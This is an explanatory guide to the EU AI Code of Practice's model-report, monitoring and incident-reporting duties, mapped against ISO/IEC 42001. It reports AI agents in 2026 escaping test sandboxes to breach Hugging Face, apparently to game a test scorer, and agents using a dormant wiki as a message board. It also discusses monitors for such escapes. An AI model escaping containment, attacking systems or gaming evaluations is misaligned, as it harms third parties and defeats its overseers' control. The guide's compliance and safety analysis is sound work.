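Under Measure 7.1, the provider gives a high-level description of the model's architecture, training method, training data, capabilities, propensities and affordances, and explains how these differ from those of its other models on the market. It describes each version on the market or in use, with any differences in risk and safeguards. It also explains how people use the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, for example as an AI agent that helps test its successor.

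The provider must also supply the model specification, which states how the provider intends the model to operate. It covers the principles the model should follow, how the model should rank conflicting instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt, the instructions the provider places before a conversation. The AI Office can compare the specification with the test results to see where the model departs from the provider's intentions.

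The Code lets a provider refer to documents that the AI Office already has, and write one report for several models if their assessments only make sense together. Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps can give less detail where their size requires it.

### Reasons for proceeding, and when they would fail

Measure 7.2 requires the provider to justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, and to include the safety margins in that justification. The provider must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders, such as governments or external evaluators, influenced the decision.

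The provider must then list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. In the earlier cyberattack example, the case for release depended on a filter that stops nine in ten attacks. The provider could write that its case fails if the filter stops fewer than 85% of attacks in a weekly test. The Code lists the occurrence of one of these conditions as a ground for updating the report, so the monitoring team needs to be able to tell when one has occurred. "The filter becomes less effective" would be too vague for that.

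### Evaluation results and five random samples

Measure 7.3 requires the provider to report the results of its risk assessment, including its risk estimates and all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and to explain how it ran and scored each test. The provider must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks from the fully elicited model. A large difference means the case for release depends heavily on the safeguards.

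For each relevant evaluation, the provider includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs so that the AI Office can interpret the results independently. Five samples will usually reveal a common fault. If the model refused the task in 30% of test runs, so that its score understates its ability, the chance that at least one of the five samples contains a refusal is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If the model refused in only 10% of runs, the chance falls to about 41%, and the AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a refusal.

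The AI Office can ask for more samples, so the provider should keep full transcripts as well as scores. The provider should also use a program to draw the samples and record the random seed, so that others can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody picked the most reassuring runs. If a particular trajectory (the step-by-step record of what an agent did) materially affects how the provider understands a risk, the provider must include it in the report too.

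### Safeguards, outside reports and the next six months

The provider describes every safety mitigation and its limitations. The Code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify. The provider must also describe its security mitigations in a similar way and relate them to the Security Goal.

Under Measure 7.4, the provider adds any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. It also explains why it chose its evaluators or, if it had none, why the Code allowed it to proceed without them. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace these reports, because certification need not include any test of a model. Anthropic describes accredited certifications, including its own for ISO/IEC 42001, as "independent validation of our risk frameworks".

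The provider also describes in general terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ, and which new safeguards it plans. Under Measure 7.5, the report also covers wider changes that affect risk management, such as a more efficient architecture or a model whose reasoning has become harder for people to read.

Some of this is commercially sensitive. EU law requires the AI Office to protect confidential information, and Samwald and colleagues specify that the AI Office will treat plans as subject to change. But the provider can't redact its plans for commercial reasons, only where national security laws that apply to it require redaction. Some nuclear evaluations might qualify, since OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

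### What an AIMS already has on file

Clause 7.5 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to identify its documents, review and approve them, control changes, and keep them available and legible. A provider can use the same procedure for its Model Reports. The approval step is especially useful because it also serves as confirmation of the report, as it does for the Framework, and a deadline runs from the date an update is confirmed.

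Several controls in Annex A supply content for the Model Report. Under A.6.2.3, an organisation documents the design and development of an AI system. Under A.6.2.7, it decides what technical documentation to provide to each group of interested parties, such as users, partners and supervisory authorities, and provides it. A provider can list the AI Office as an interested party under that control and the Model Report as the document the Office needs. The information for users covered by A.8.2 may supply descriptions of intended uses and known limits. The Code's deadlines belong under A.8.5, the control on reporting obligations.

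Control A.8.3, titled "External reporting", requires a way for outsiders to report a system's adverse impacts to the organisation. It doesn't require the organisation to send anything to a regulator.

| Measure | Closest requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 | What the provider must add | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 Description | A.6.2.3 and A.6.2.7: design records and technical documentation | Propensities, all versions of the model, and the model specification | Partly covered |
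| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | None | An argued case for acceptability, and the conditions under which it fails | Not covered |
| 7.3 Results and mitigations | Clauses 8.2 and 8.3: records of risk assessment and treatment | Evaluation details, random samples, limits of safeguards and six-month plans | Partly covered |
| 7.4 External reports | None | Outside evaluators' and security reviewers' reports | Not covered |
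| 7.5 Changes in the risk landscape | None | Technical developments that affect risk management | Not covered |
| 7.6 Updates | Clauses 7.5.2 and 8.2: document updates and repeated risk assessments | The Code's grounds and deadlines, and a changelog with reasons | Partly covered |
| 7.7 Access for the AI Office | None | Delivery on time and without redactions | Not covered |
| 10.1 Records on request | Clause 7.5.3: storage and retention | The required contents and the ten-year period | Partly covered |
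| 10.2 Published summaries | None | A public account of risks and safeguards | Not covered |

Measure 7.2 has no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001, because clause 6.1.3 lets a manager accept the remaining risk without setting out an argument that would convince an outsider. Someone who knows both the test results and the Framework will have to write that argument, and a compliance team working from existing records is unlikely to manage it alone.

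### A calendar for a release on 11 October 2027

The invented provider from earlier notifies the Commission on 6 September 2027 and releases its first model with systemic risk on Monday 11 October. On 17 January 2028, it gives the model a tool for running code on remote servers, which materially changes what the model can do. In February and March, it makes two small improvements through further training.

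| Date | What the Code requires | What an AIMS would have produced by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2027 | A confirmed Framework, two weeks before release | Nothing |
| 4 October 2027 | AI Office access to the Framework, if the provider confirmed it on 27 September | Nothing |
| 11 October 2027 | The Model Report, or an interim report | A check before deployment under A.6.2.5, but no report |
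| 1 November 2027 | The full report, if the provider used the 15 extra business days | Nothing |
| Before 17 January 2028 | A full risk assessment and an updated report | A new risk assessment under clause 8.2, but no report |
| 21 January 2028 | AI Office access to the update, if the provider confirmed it on 14 January | Nothing |
| 11 April 2028 | The six-monthly update, on a cautious reading | Nothing |
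| 11 October 2037 | Earliest end of the ten-year retention period | A retention rule, with a period the provider chose |

An AIMS would have prompted work before the release and before the January change, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not include the Code's dates, so the provider has to add them to its own procedures.

The 15 extra business days are of limited help. The provider can use them only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, and the interim report must already contain the information that Measures 7.2 and 7.5 require. The provider can therefore postpone the model description and the detailed test results, which a certified company may largely have on file, but not the argument for release. Friday 29 October is a safer target for the full report because 1 November is a public holiday in Belgium.

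For the January change, the provider must finish the full assessment and the update before customers get the new tool. The provider has five business days from confirming the update to send it to the AI Office, so the office may receive it a few days after customers get the tool. If a change is not deliberate, such as the discovery of a new jailbreak, the Code calls for an update within a reasonable time.

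The six-monthly update applies to the provider's most capable models on the market. A provider can skip it if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. In this example, the small improvements in February and March rule out the first exception, even if neither weakened the case for release. The Code does not specify whether the January update restarts the six months. If it does, the next update is due on 21 July 2028. A provider working to the April date would have to give outside evaluators the model by 14 March to allow them 20 business days.

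OpenAI's public summary of its Framework sets a looser rule than the Code. OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update, and considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not "materially changed". On the natural reading of Measure 7.6, the equivalent exemption also requires the model's propensities and affordances to have stayed the same. If a model became more likely to deceive but no more capable, its report would need an update under the Code but might not under OpenAI's rule. The full Framework may be stricter.

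Frequent releases may make the six-monthly update uncommon. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and, according to its *Announcements*, introduced Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days later. At that pace, a provider will spend more time writing reports for new models than updating old ones, and reusable templates will save it more work than a six-monthly reminder.

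### Records for the AI Office and summaries for the public

Under Measure 10.1, the AI Office can request detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations. The provider must keep these records up to date and retain them for at least ten years after it places the model on the market, twice the minimum period for incident records. Clause 7.5.3 already requires an organisation to keep its records legible. Over ten years, that may mean converting files from old formats or keeping the software that reads them.

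Signatories must also keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk management. They can leave this material where it is and compile it when the AI Office asks, and an index is enough to make that practical. This duty partly answers Martino Lena's objection about undisclosed safety choices, since the AI Office can request a Signatory's key decisions, but it first has to know which ones to ask about. She also mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, which could let officials see such choices as staff make them.

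Measure 10.2 applies the same publication rules to Model Reports as to the Framework. A Model Report summary includes high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. A Signatory need not publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model.

### How system cards compare with Model Reports

OpenAI has published a summary of its Framework, but the nearest public equivalents to Model Report summaries are system cards, in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards. The 2026 cards from OpenAI and Anthropic are not titled as summaries under the Code. OpenAI records its assessments in a separate Model Report and also publishes details in system cards or other reporting.

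Anthropic tests its models against both its Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the second framework addresses SB 53, a California law, and "other regulatory requirements". Those requirements could include the Code, but it's unclear from the wording whether this is the Framework Anthropic gives the AI Office.

A system card could still meet Measure 10.2, which requires only high-level descriptions. Recent cards also contain some of what belongs in a full Model Report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that these are one model with two levels of safeguards, and that only vetted users get direct access to the less restricted version. Measure 7.1 requires the same kind of distinction. The card also reports that outside testing by METR was consistent with Anthropic's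 own assessment of AI research capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes external evaluations by the UK's AISI and Apollo Research, and nearly 30 pages on how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. Its section on data and training is about a page long. That may be enough for a high-level description, but Measure 10.1 requires OpenAI to keep a much fuller account of the architecture on file.

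System cards are a less reliable guide to why a developer decided to proceed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, but refers readers to a separate Risk Report from August 2026 for that rating. A Model Report can use such a reference only if the AI Office already has the other document, and must also state the conditions under which the case for release would fail.

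Outsiders also have limited means of checking the results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in that card. Some depended on internal test software, very large amounts of computing power or settings that the public service doesn't offer. According to the analysis, this is common across the industry. The AI Office is better able to check results because it receives the random samples and can request more.

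A company's own risk categories may not match the Code's either. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as the tracked capability categories. Harmful manipulation is not among them, and OpenAI's governance framework describes the company's approach to that risk as exploratory. Because harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four specified risks, a Model Report must include an estimate of it, however uncertain.

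The GPT-6.2 card has a changelog, as an updated Model Report must. OpenAI also published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an October update to those two models. The new card shows that OpenAI tested the updated models again, but not whether the company updated their Model Reports, or whether it did so before customers received the changes. The AI Office can check both from the version dates in the reports' changelogs.

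## Monitoring a released model and reporting serious incidents

Measure 3.5 requires the provider to keep monitoring a model after release, because customers connect it to new tools and attackers look for ways around its safeguards. If the model contributes to serious harm, Commitment 9 requires the provider to tell the AI Office, within two days in the most urgent cases. A provider certified to ISO/IEC 42001 already has procedures for monitoring and for correcting failures, but the standard doesn't require it to report incidents to any authority.

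### What the provider has to monitor

Under Measure 3.5, the provider gathers information about the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. It uses this information to judge whether a risk it accepted could become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. It must also use its best efforts to collect information that helps it forecast when a model will reach the next risk tier.

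Samwald and colleagues list 11 example methods. A provider has to take them into account but need not use them all. Some rely on reports from outsiders, through feedback forms, anonymous channels or bug bounties. Others require the provider to look for problems itself, for example by searching public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model, or by analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. A provider can also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before it answers, which outsiders usually can't see. If the provider builds the model into its own products, it must monitor the model there too.

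The AI Office discussed usage data with the Signatory Taskforce on 17 July 2026. According to CADE Project, it explained how information about real-world use and behaviour could support monitoring and complement pre-release tests. Digital Magazin reports the AI Office as saying that usage analysis can form part of monitoring under Measure 3.5 and feed into several steps of the risk assessment. The magazine's own conclusion, that providers now have to observe how people use their models, is stronger than that statement. The Measure itself lists log analysis only as an example.

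Usage data is still worth collecting because it can show that a test no longer matches how customers use the model. Suppose a provider tested its model on tasks that took an agent up to an hour, and the logs show that one customer in twenty now runs agents for a day. The test results are weak evidence of what those agents can do, so the provider needs a longer test.

Raising useful alerts across millions of mostly harmless runs is much harder than detecting a problem in a single run. Küsters draws this distinction in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the European policy institute cep, and concludes that monitoring chains of thought offers little practical protection.

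To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose a provider runs 2 million agent sessions a day, and in two of them the agent tries to break out of its sandbox. A monitor that catches 90% of such attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions produces about 2,000 false alerts a day and fewer than two real ones. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them takes about 21 people working eight-hour days. If the provider adds a second automated check that removes 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones, staff review about 22 alerts a day, one or two of them real. This improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes, so the provider should test them together. Küsters's objection is a good reason to measure the whole alert system, but it does not show that such monitoring can't work.

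Measure 3.5 applies from the day a provider places a model on the market until the provider withdraws it. Commitment 9 covers the model's entire lifecycle, so a provider also needs a way to notice incidents involving unreleased models.

### Free access for outside evaluators

After release, a provider must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions on the market, its chains of thought where available, and the versions with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version. Those last versions matter because when the public version refuses a request, an evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a safeguard has hidden it. The provider is exempt from this duty for any risk on which the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

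Evaluators can work through an online interface, on the provider's premises or on hardware it supplies. The provider publishes its criteria for choosing among applicants and can set stricter criteria and security rules for the less protected versions. It may use the evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and may not train its models on their tests without express permission.

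The provider also may not retaliate against evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. This protection applies as long as they do not intentionally:

- disrupt the service without permission;
- misuse confidential user data;
- use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public.

Evaluators also must not use their findings as a threat and must follow the provider's published disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. If an evaluator reports a flaw on Monday 17 January 2028, the provider can normally delay publication until 28 February at the latest. A provider whose standard terms ban attempts to bypass safeguards should give evaluators a written exception, because an automated system might otherwise suspend their accounts.

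### Where the ISO monitoring controls stop

Clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to decide what to monitor, how and when. Control A.6.2.6 requires it to document what an AI system needs during operation, including at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support. Control A.6.2.8 requires it to decide when to keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use.

A company could satisfy all three by tracking uptime, response times and error rates, and still learn almost nothing about whether criminals were using the model to plan attacks. The standard also has no equivalent of free access for outside evaluators, so Measure 3.5 is *partly covered*. The logs are the most useful part to reuse. To rely on them for the Code, the provider should extend them to agents it runs internally and record which model version and tools each session used.

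### How a provider learns of an incident

Measure 9.1 requires a provider to consider the same methods when it looks for serious incidents. The provider must also review outside sources, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. To make reporting easier, it must tell users and companies that build on or modify its model about any direct channel for reporting incidents to the provider or to the authorities.

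Three cases involving OpenAI in 2026 show why the outside sources matter. In each, other people made the activity public before OpenAI did:

- Hugging Face announced in July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, without knowing whose agent it was.
- Four researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used DseWiki, a dormant German wiki, as a message board from 11 May to 2 July. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that they counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents.
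- Independent security researchers reported in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that OpenAI could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit.

Control A.8.3 covers reports from outsiders, and A.3.3 covers reports from staff. Both help a company learn of serious incidents, but neither requires it to search news reports or incident databases, so it could conform to both by relying only on the reports it receives.

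### Four deadlines for the initial report

The deadline for the initial report depends on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly.

| Outcome | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
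| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident, which may be long after it happened. A suspicion that is reasonably likely to be right is enough to require a report, even without proof. The Code allows late reports only in exceptional circumstances.

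One incident can have several reporting deadlines. Suppose a provider learns on Monday 4 October 2027 that criminals used its model to break into a hospital's network. Its report on the breach is due by 9 October. On 7 October it learns that a patient died because of the attack, so it has until 17 October to report the death. If the attack also caused serious and irreversible disruption and the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, the provider must report the disruption within two days of learning of its model's involvement.

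While an incident remains unresolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks after the initial report. An incident is resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Restoring a hacked server would not resolve an incident if the agent could do the same thing again. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. If several similar incidents happen within these periods, the provider can combine them in one report, but it must meet the deadlines for the earliest one.

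The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template follows the list of information in Measure 9.2. The law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that it would have expected a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A provider can make up for the missing field by putting the status and a reference number at the top of each report.

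### Corrective action without a report

A provider can use the corrective action steps in clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 to investigate an incident. But that clause deals with nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement, and an incident can happen without one. For example, a model might escape a sandbox in an unexpected way even though staff built and checked the sandbox exactly as the procedure required. The provider's procedure should therefore require an investigation of every suspected serious incident, whether or not there was a nonconformity.

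Control A.8.4 sounds closest to Commitment 9. It requires a plan for informing a system's users about incidents, but it sets no deadline or severity threshold and doesn't mention regulators. A company could conform with a plan to post service notices on its website.

| Measure | Closest requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 | What the provider must add | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Monitoring after release | Clause 9.1, A.6.2.6 and A.6.2.8: monitoring and event logs | Monitoring for systemic risk, and free access for outside evaluators | Partly covered |
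| 9.1 Finding incidents | A.3.3 and A.8.3: reports from staff and outsiders | Searches of outside sources, and channels for companies that build on the model | Partly covered |
| 9.2 Information | Clause 10.2: causes, corrective action and records | The nine items of information | Partly covered |
| 9.3 Deadlines | None; A.8.4 covers users only | All deadlines, thresholds and recipients | Not covered |
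| 9.4 Retention | Clause 7.5.3: control of records | The five-year minimum | Partly covered |

### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. METR investigated the case in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

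Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack by itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face published a disclosure on 16 July and reported the intrusion to the police. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Measure 9.2 requires nine items of information. The provider has to include the first seven in its initial report, as far as it knows them, and record what is still missing. The table applies the list to this case, using public accounts.

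| Information required | In the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates, approximate if necessary | The weekend of 11 and 12 July, or from 9 July on another account |
| 2. The harm and the victim | Compromised production systems at Hugging Face |
| 3. The chain of events | Escape from a sandbox during a cybersecurity test, then the attack |
| 4. The model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model |
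| 5. Material that shows the model's involvement | Agent logs, and Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack |
| 6. The provider's response | Containing the agents and strengthening safeguards |
| 7. Recommendations to the authorities, if any | For example, warning other providers that run similar tests |
| 8. Root cause analysis | Why the sandbox failed and why the agents attacked |
| 9. Related patterns from monitoring | Earlier activity outside the test environment, including near misses |

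The earlier starting date comes from Stegmüller, in *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Such a difference need not delay a report, since the Code accepts approximate dates.

The root cause takes longer to establish. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The two explanations could call for different corrective measures. Moving the answers elsewhere might help against agents trying to steal them, but would do little to stop agents investigating the scorer.

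The agents' activity on the German wiki ended on 2 July, about a week before the earliest date for the attack. If OpenAI had reason to connect the two, item 9 would require it to describe the wiki activity in its report on Hugging Face, even if that activity was not itself a serious incident.

### How the deadline moves with the date of awareness

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. If that was when it became aware, the five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach ended on 25 July. If it became aware earlier, the deadline would also have been earlier.

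| When the provider becomes aware | Initial report due | Next update, if the case is unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July, from an alert during the attack | 17 July | 14 August |
| 16 July, on reading Hugging Face's disclosure | 21 July | 18 August |
| 20 July, from its own investigation | 25 July | 22 August |

The first two rows are hypothetical. The last column assumes the provider files its initial report on the final day. Because the four weeks run from the initial report, a provider that files early must also send its first update early. If OpenAI filed on 21 July, its next update was due on 18 August.

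This deadline fell on Saturday, 25 July. The Code sets it in days, but gives providers five *business* days to send the AI Office a Framework. A provider therefore should not assume it has until Monday.

The date of resolution is also partly a matter of judgement. If OpenAI had finished its corrective measures on 31 August, its final report would have been due by 30 October. If it was still changing how it contains agents then, it would have had to keep sending updates.

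### What OpenAI filed and when

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. By the officials' account, OpenAI told the Commission about its incident by 21 July, within about a day of its discovery.

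Euractiv confirms that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but gives no date. The early notice would have met the deadline if it contained the seven items, with any gaps marked. If it was only a telephone call and the written report followed in August, the report was late under the Code. The public accounts don't show which happened.

The duty to report already applied in July, although the Commission could not fine providers until 2 August.

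Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which relies on Reuters, says that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed a report about the wiki but would not say when it arrived. Swissinfo, carrying a report by the news agency EFE, gives the same account. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. EFE quotes Regnier as confirming "an incident report" from OpenAI without naming the incident, so he may have meant the Hugging Face incident. Their version is somewhat more likely because Reuters and EFE both understood him to mean the wiki.

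A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems case, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. Alternatively, OpenAI may not have thought the researchers' claims were likely enough to be true. A provider in that position should write down what it checked and why it decided not to report, because the AI Office may ask.

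### Is a cyberattack a "serious incident"?

Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This list does not include cybersecurity breaches, which the Code adds with the five-day deadline. Under the Code's glossary, however, the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict.

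A provider could therefore argue that it only has to report a breach that also causes one of the four listed outcomes. Whether the Hugging Face breach did so is uncertain:

- Personal data offers the most plausible route. EU data protection law protects a fundamental right, and unauthorised access can breach it even if nobody copies anything. The OECD entry says that the attackers stole no customer data, but that leaves open whether the agents could read any.
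- Repairing compromised systems costs money, which might count as harm to property. DLA Piper notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, and how much harm is "serious" is an obvious example.
- Hugging Face would have to qualify as critical infrastructure, and the disruption would have to be irreversible. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that it was.

The OECD's monitor classified the breach as an incident because it compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. The classification carries little legal weight, since software generated the explanation and the OECD does not present it as an official view.

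However, there is a good argument that a breach can be reportable before it causes any of the four outcomes. The Code specifically names theft of model weights as a reportable breach, and a stolen model may not have hurt anyone by the time the provider discovers the theft. A rule that required one of the four outcomes would exclude the case the Code's drafters had in mind. The Code also calls for an interpretation that helps assess and mitigate systemic risk. But its drafters could not expand the Act, so the argument is stronger against a Signatory, which committed to meeting the five-day deadline, than against a provider that never signed.

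The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), covers providers of high-risk AI systems and leaves aside the separate duty in Article 55, so it won't resolve this dispute.

### Does the duty cover an unreleased model?

According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal research model that it never released. Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development done before a provider places a model on the market or puts it into service. Küsters therefore concludes that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

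The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this rule works when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. The Act's wording supports Küsters here, because it defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose to gather data. An accidental attack on another company does not fit that description well, even though its effects were real.

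One stronger reply to his view is that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that OpenAI had already released that model in Europe, so Article 2(8)'s exclusion for pre-release testing can't cover tests of it. OpenAI could answer that the unreleased model did most of the damage, but the Code requires a report even if a model was only indirectly involved.

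Recital 115 of the Act also refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. Recitals are not binding, but this one suggests that lawmakers did not mean to limit reporting to what customers do with a finished product. Stegmüller, citing Euronews, writes that a Commission official similarly said the Act can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market. Experts were divided on this, and the dispute was still open when Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported on 17 October that the AI Office was investigating both companies.

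*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be, which seems right. OpenAI's duty to report is easiest to establish because a released model took part. If only an unreleased model escaped next time, and it broke into a company's servers without reaching personal data or causing lasting damage, a non-signatory would have a reasonable case that the Act does not require a report. A Signatory would have a weaker case, because Commitment 9 covers the entire model lifecycle.

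MLex reports that lawmakers and legal experts are discussing whether to update the Act to cover models that are still in testing. For now, a Signatory would be wise to report doubtful cases, because an unnecessary report takes some staff time, while a missing one may be evidence of an infringement. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal cautions that it is unclear whether this will hold in practice.

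### Severity classes for an existing incident procedure

Many companies rate incidents by how much they disrupt their own service. On that scale, the Hugging Face breach might have received a low rating, since OpenAI's customers could have kept working throughout. A provider should add severity classes based on harm to others.

| Class | What has happened or probably happened | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
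| A | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Report within 2 days |
| B | Serious cybersecurity breach | Report within 5 days |
| C | Death | Report within 10 days |
| D | Other serious harm listed in the Code | Report within 15 days |
| E | A near miss | Record it and look for patterns |

If staff can't decide between two classes, they should work to the shorter deadline. They should also treat a breach as class B from the start, and collect the facts while lawyers decide whether it meets the Act's definition. Class E doesn't require a report by itself, but a near miss can still require an update to the Model Report.

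### A rule for when awareness begins

The Code does not specify whose knowledge counts as the provider's. An engineer may suspect something on Monday, a manager may hear of it on Wednesday, and the legal team may confirm it the following week. If the provider counts from the legal team's confirmation, it could miss a five-day deadline before anyone starts the report. A cautious rule might read: "The period starts when any employee or contractor first has reason to think that one of our models was probably involved."

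The provider also needs staff who can act on weekends. If a hospital's warning arrives on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday, a two-day deadline may already have passed. The provider could argue that it only became aware on Monday, but it would be relying on its own failure to check.

Public reports should also trigger a check. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had attacked it, any laboratory running agents in cybersecurity tests had reason to search its logs. A provider could require such a search within 24 hours of any credible report of an AI attack from an unknown source. If the search began on 16 July and found a match the next day, the initial report would be due on 22 July.

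### Channels for companies that build on the model

Companies that sell products built on the model will often see harm before the provider does. The provider can give them a monitored address and a short form, and require them by contract to report suspected serious incidents within 24 hours. The form should ask for the model version, the time, the harm and any logs the company can share. The provider should also tell them how to contact the AI Office directly, if a channel exists.

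These companies may have their own reporting duties. If a recruitment tool or medical device counts as a high-risk AI system, its provider must report serious incidents under Article 73. One company's report does not replace the other's, so the contract should require them to share the facts and agree on dates where they can.

The provider of a model that anyone can download may not know who uses it. A reporting address in the files released with the model is then the most practical substitute for a contract.

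### Records of near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Suppose an agent finds a password for another company's server and tries to log in, but an outgoing firewall blocks it. Under the Code, the blocked attempt may later form part of item 9 in a serious incident report, even though many teams would close the alert as a success.

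For each near miss, the provider should record:

- the date, the model version and the task the agent was working on;
- what the agent did and what could have followed;
- which safeguard stopped it, or whether it stopped by chance;
- who reviewed the case and what they changed.

Someone should review these records as a set at least once a month. One blocked login may be an accident, but five in a month during the same kind of test suggest that the test encourages agents to leave the sandbox. The provider can then treat the pattern as a nonconformity under clause 10.2 and fix the test before an agent gets past the firewall.
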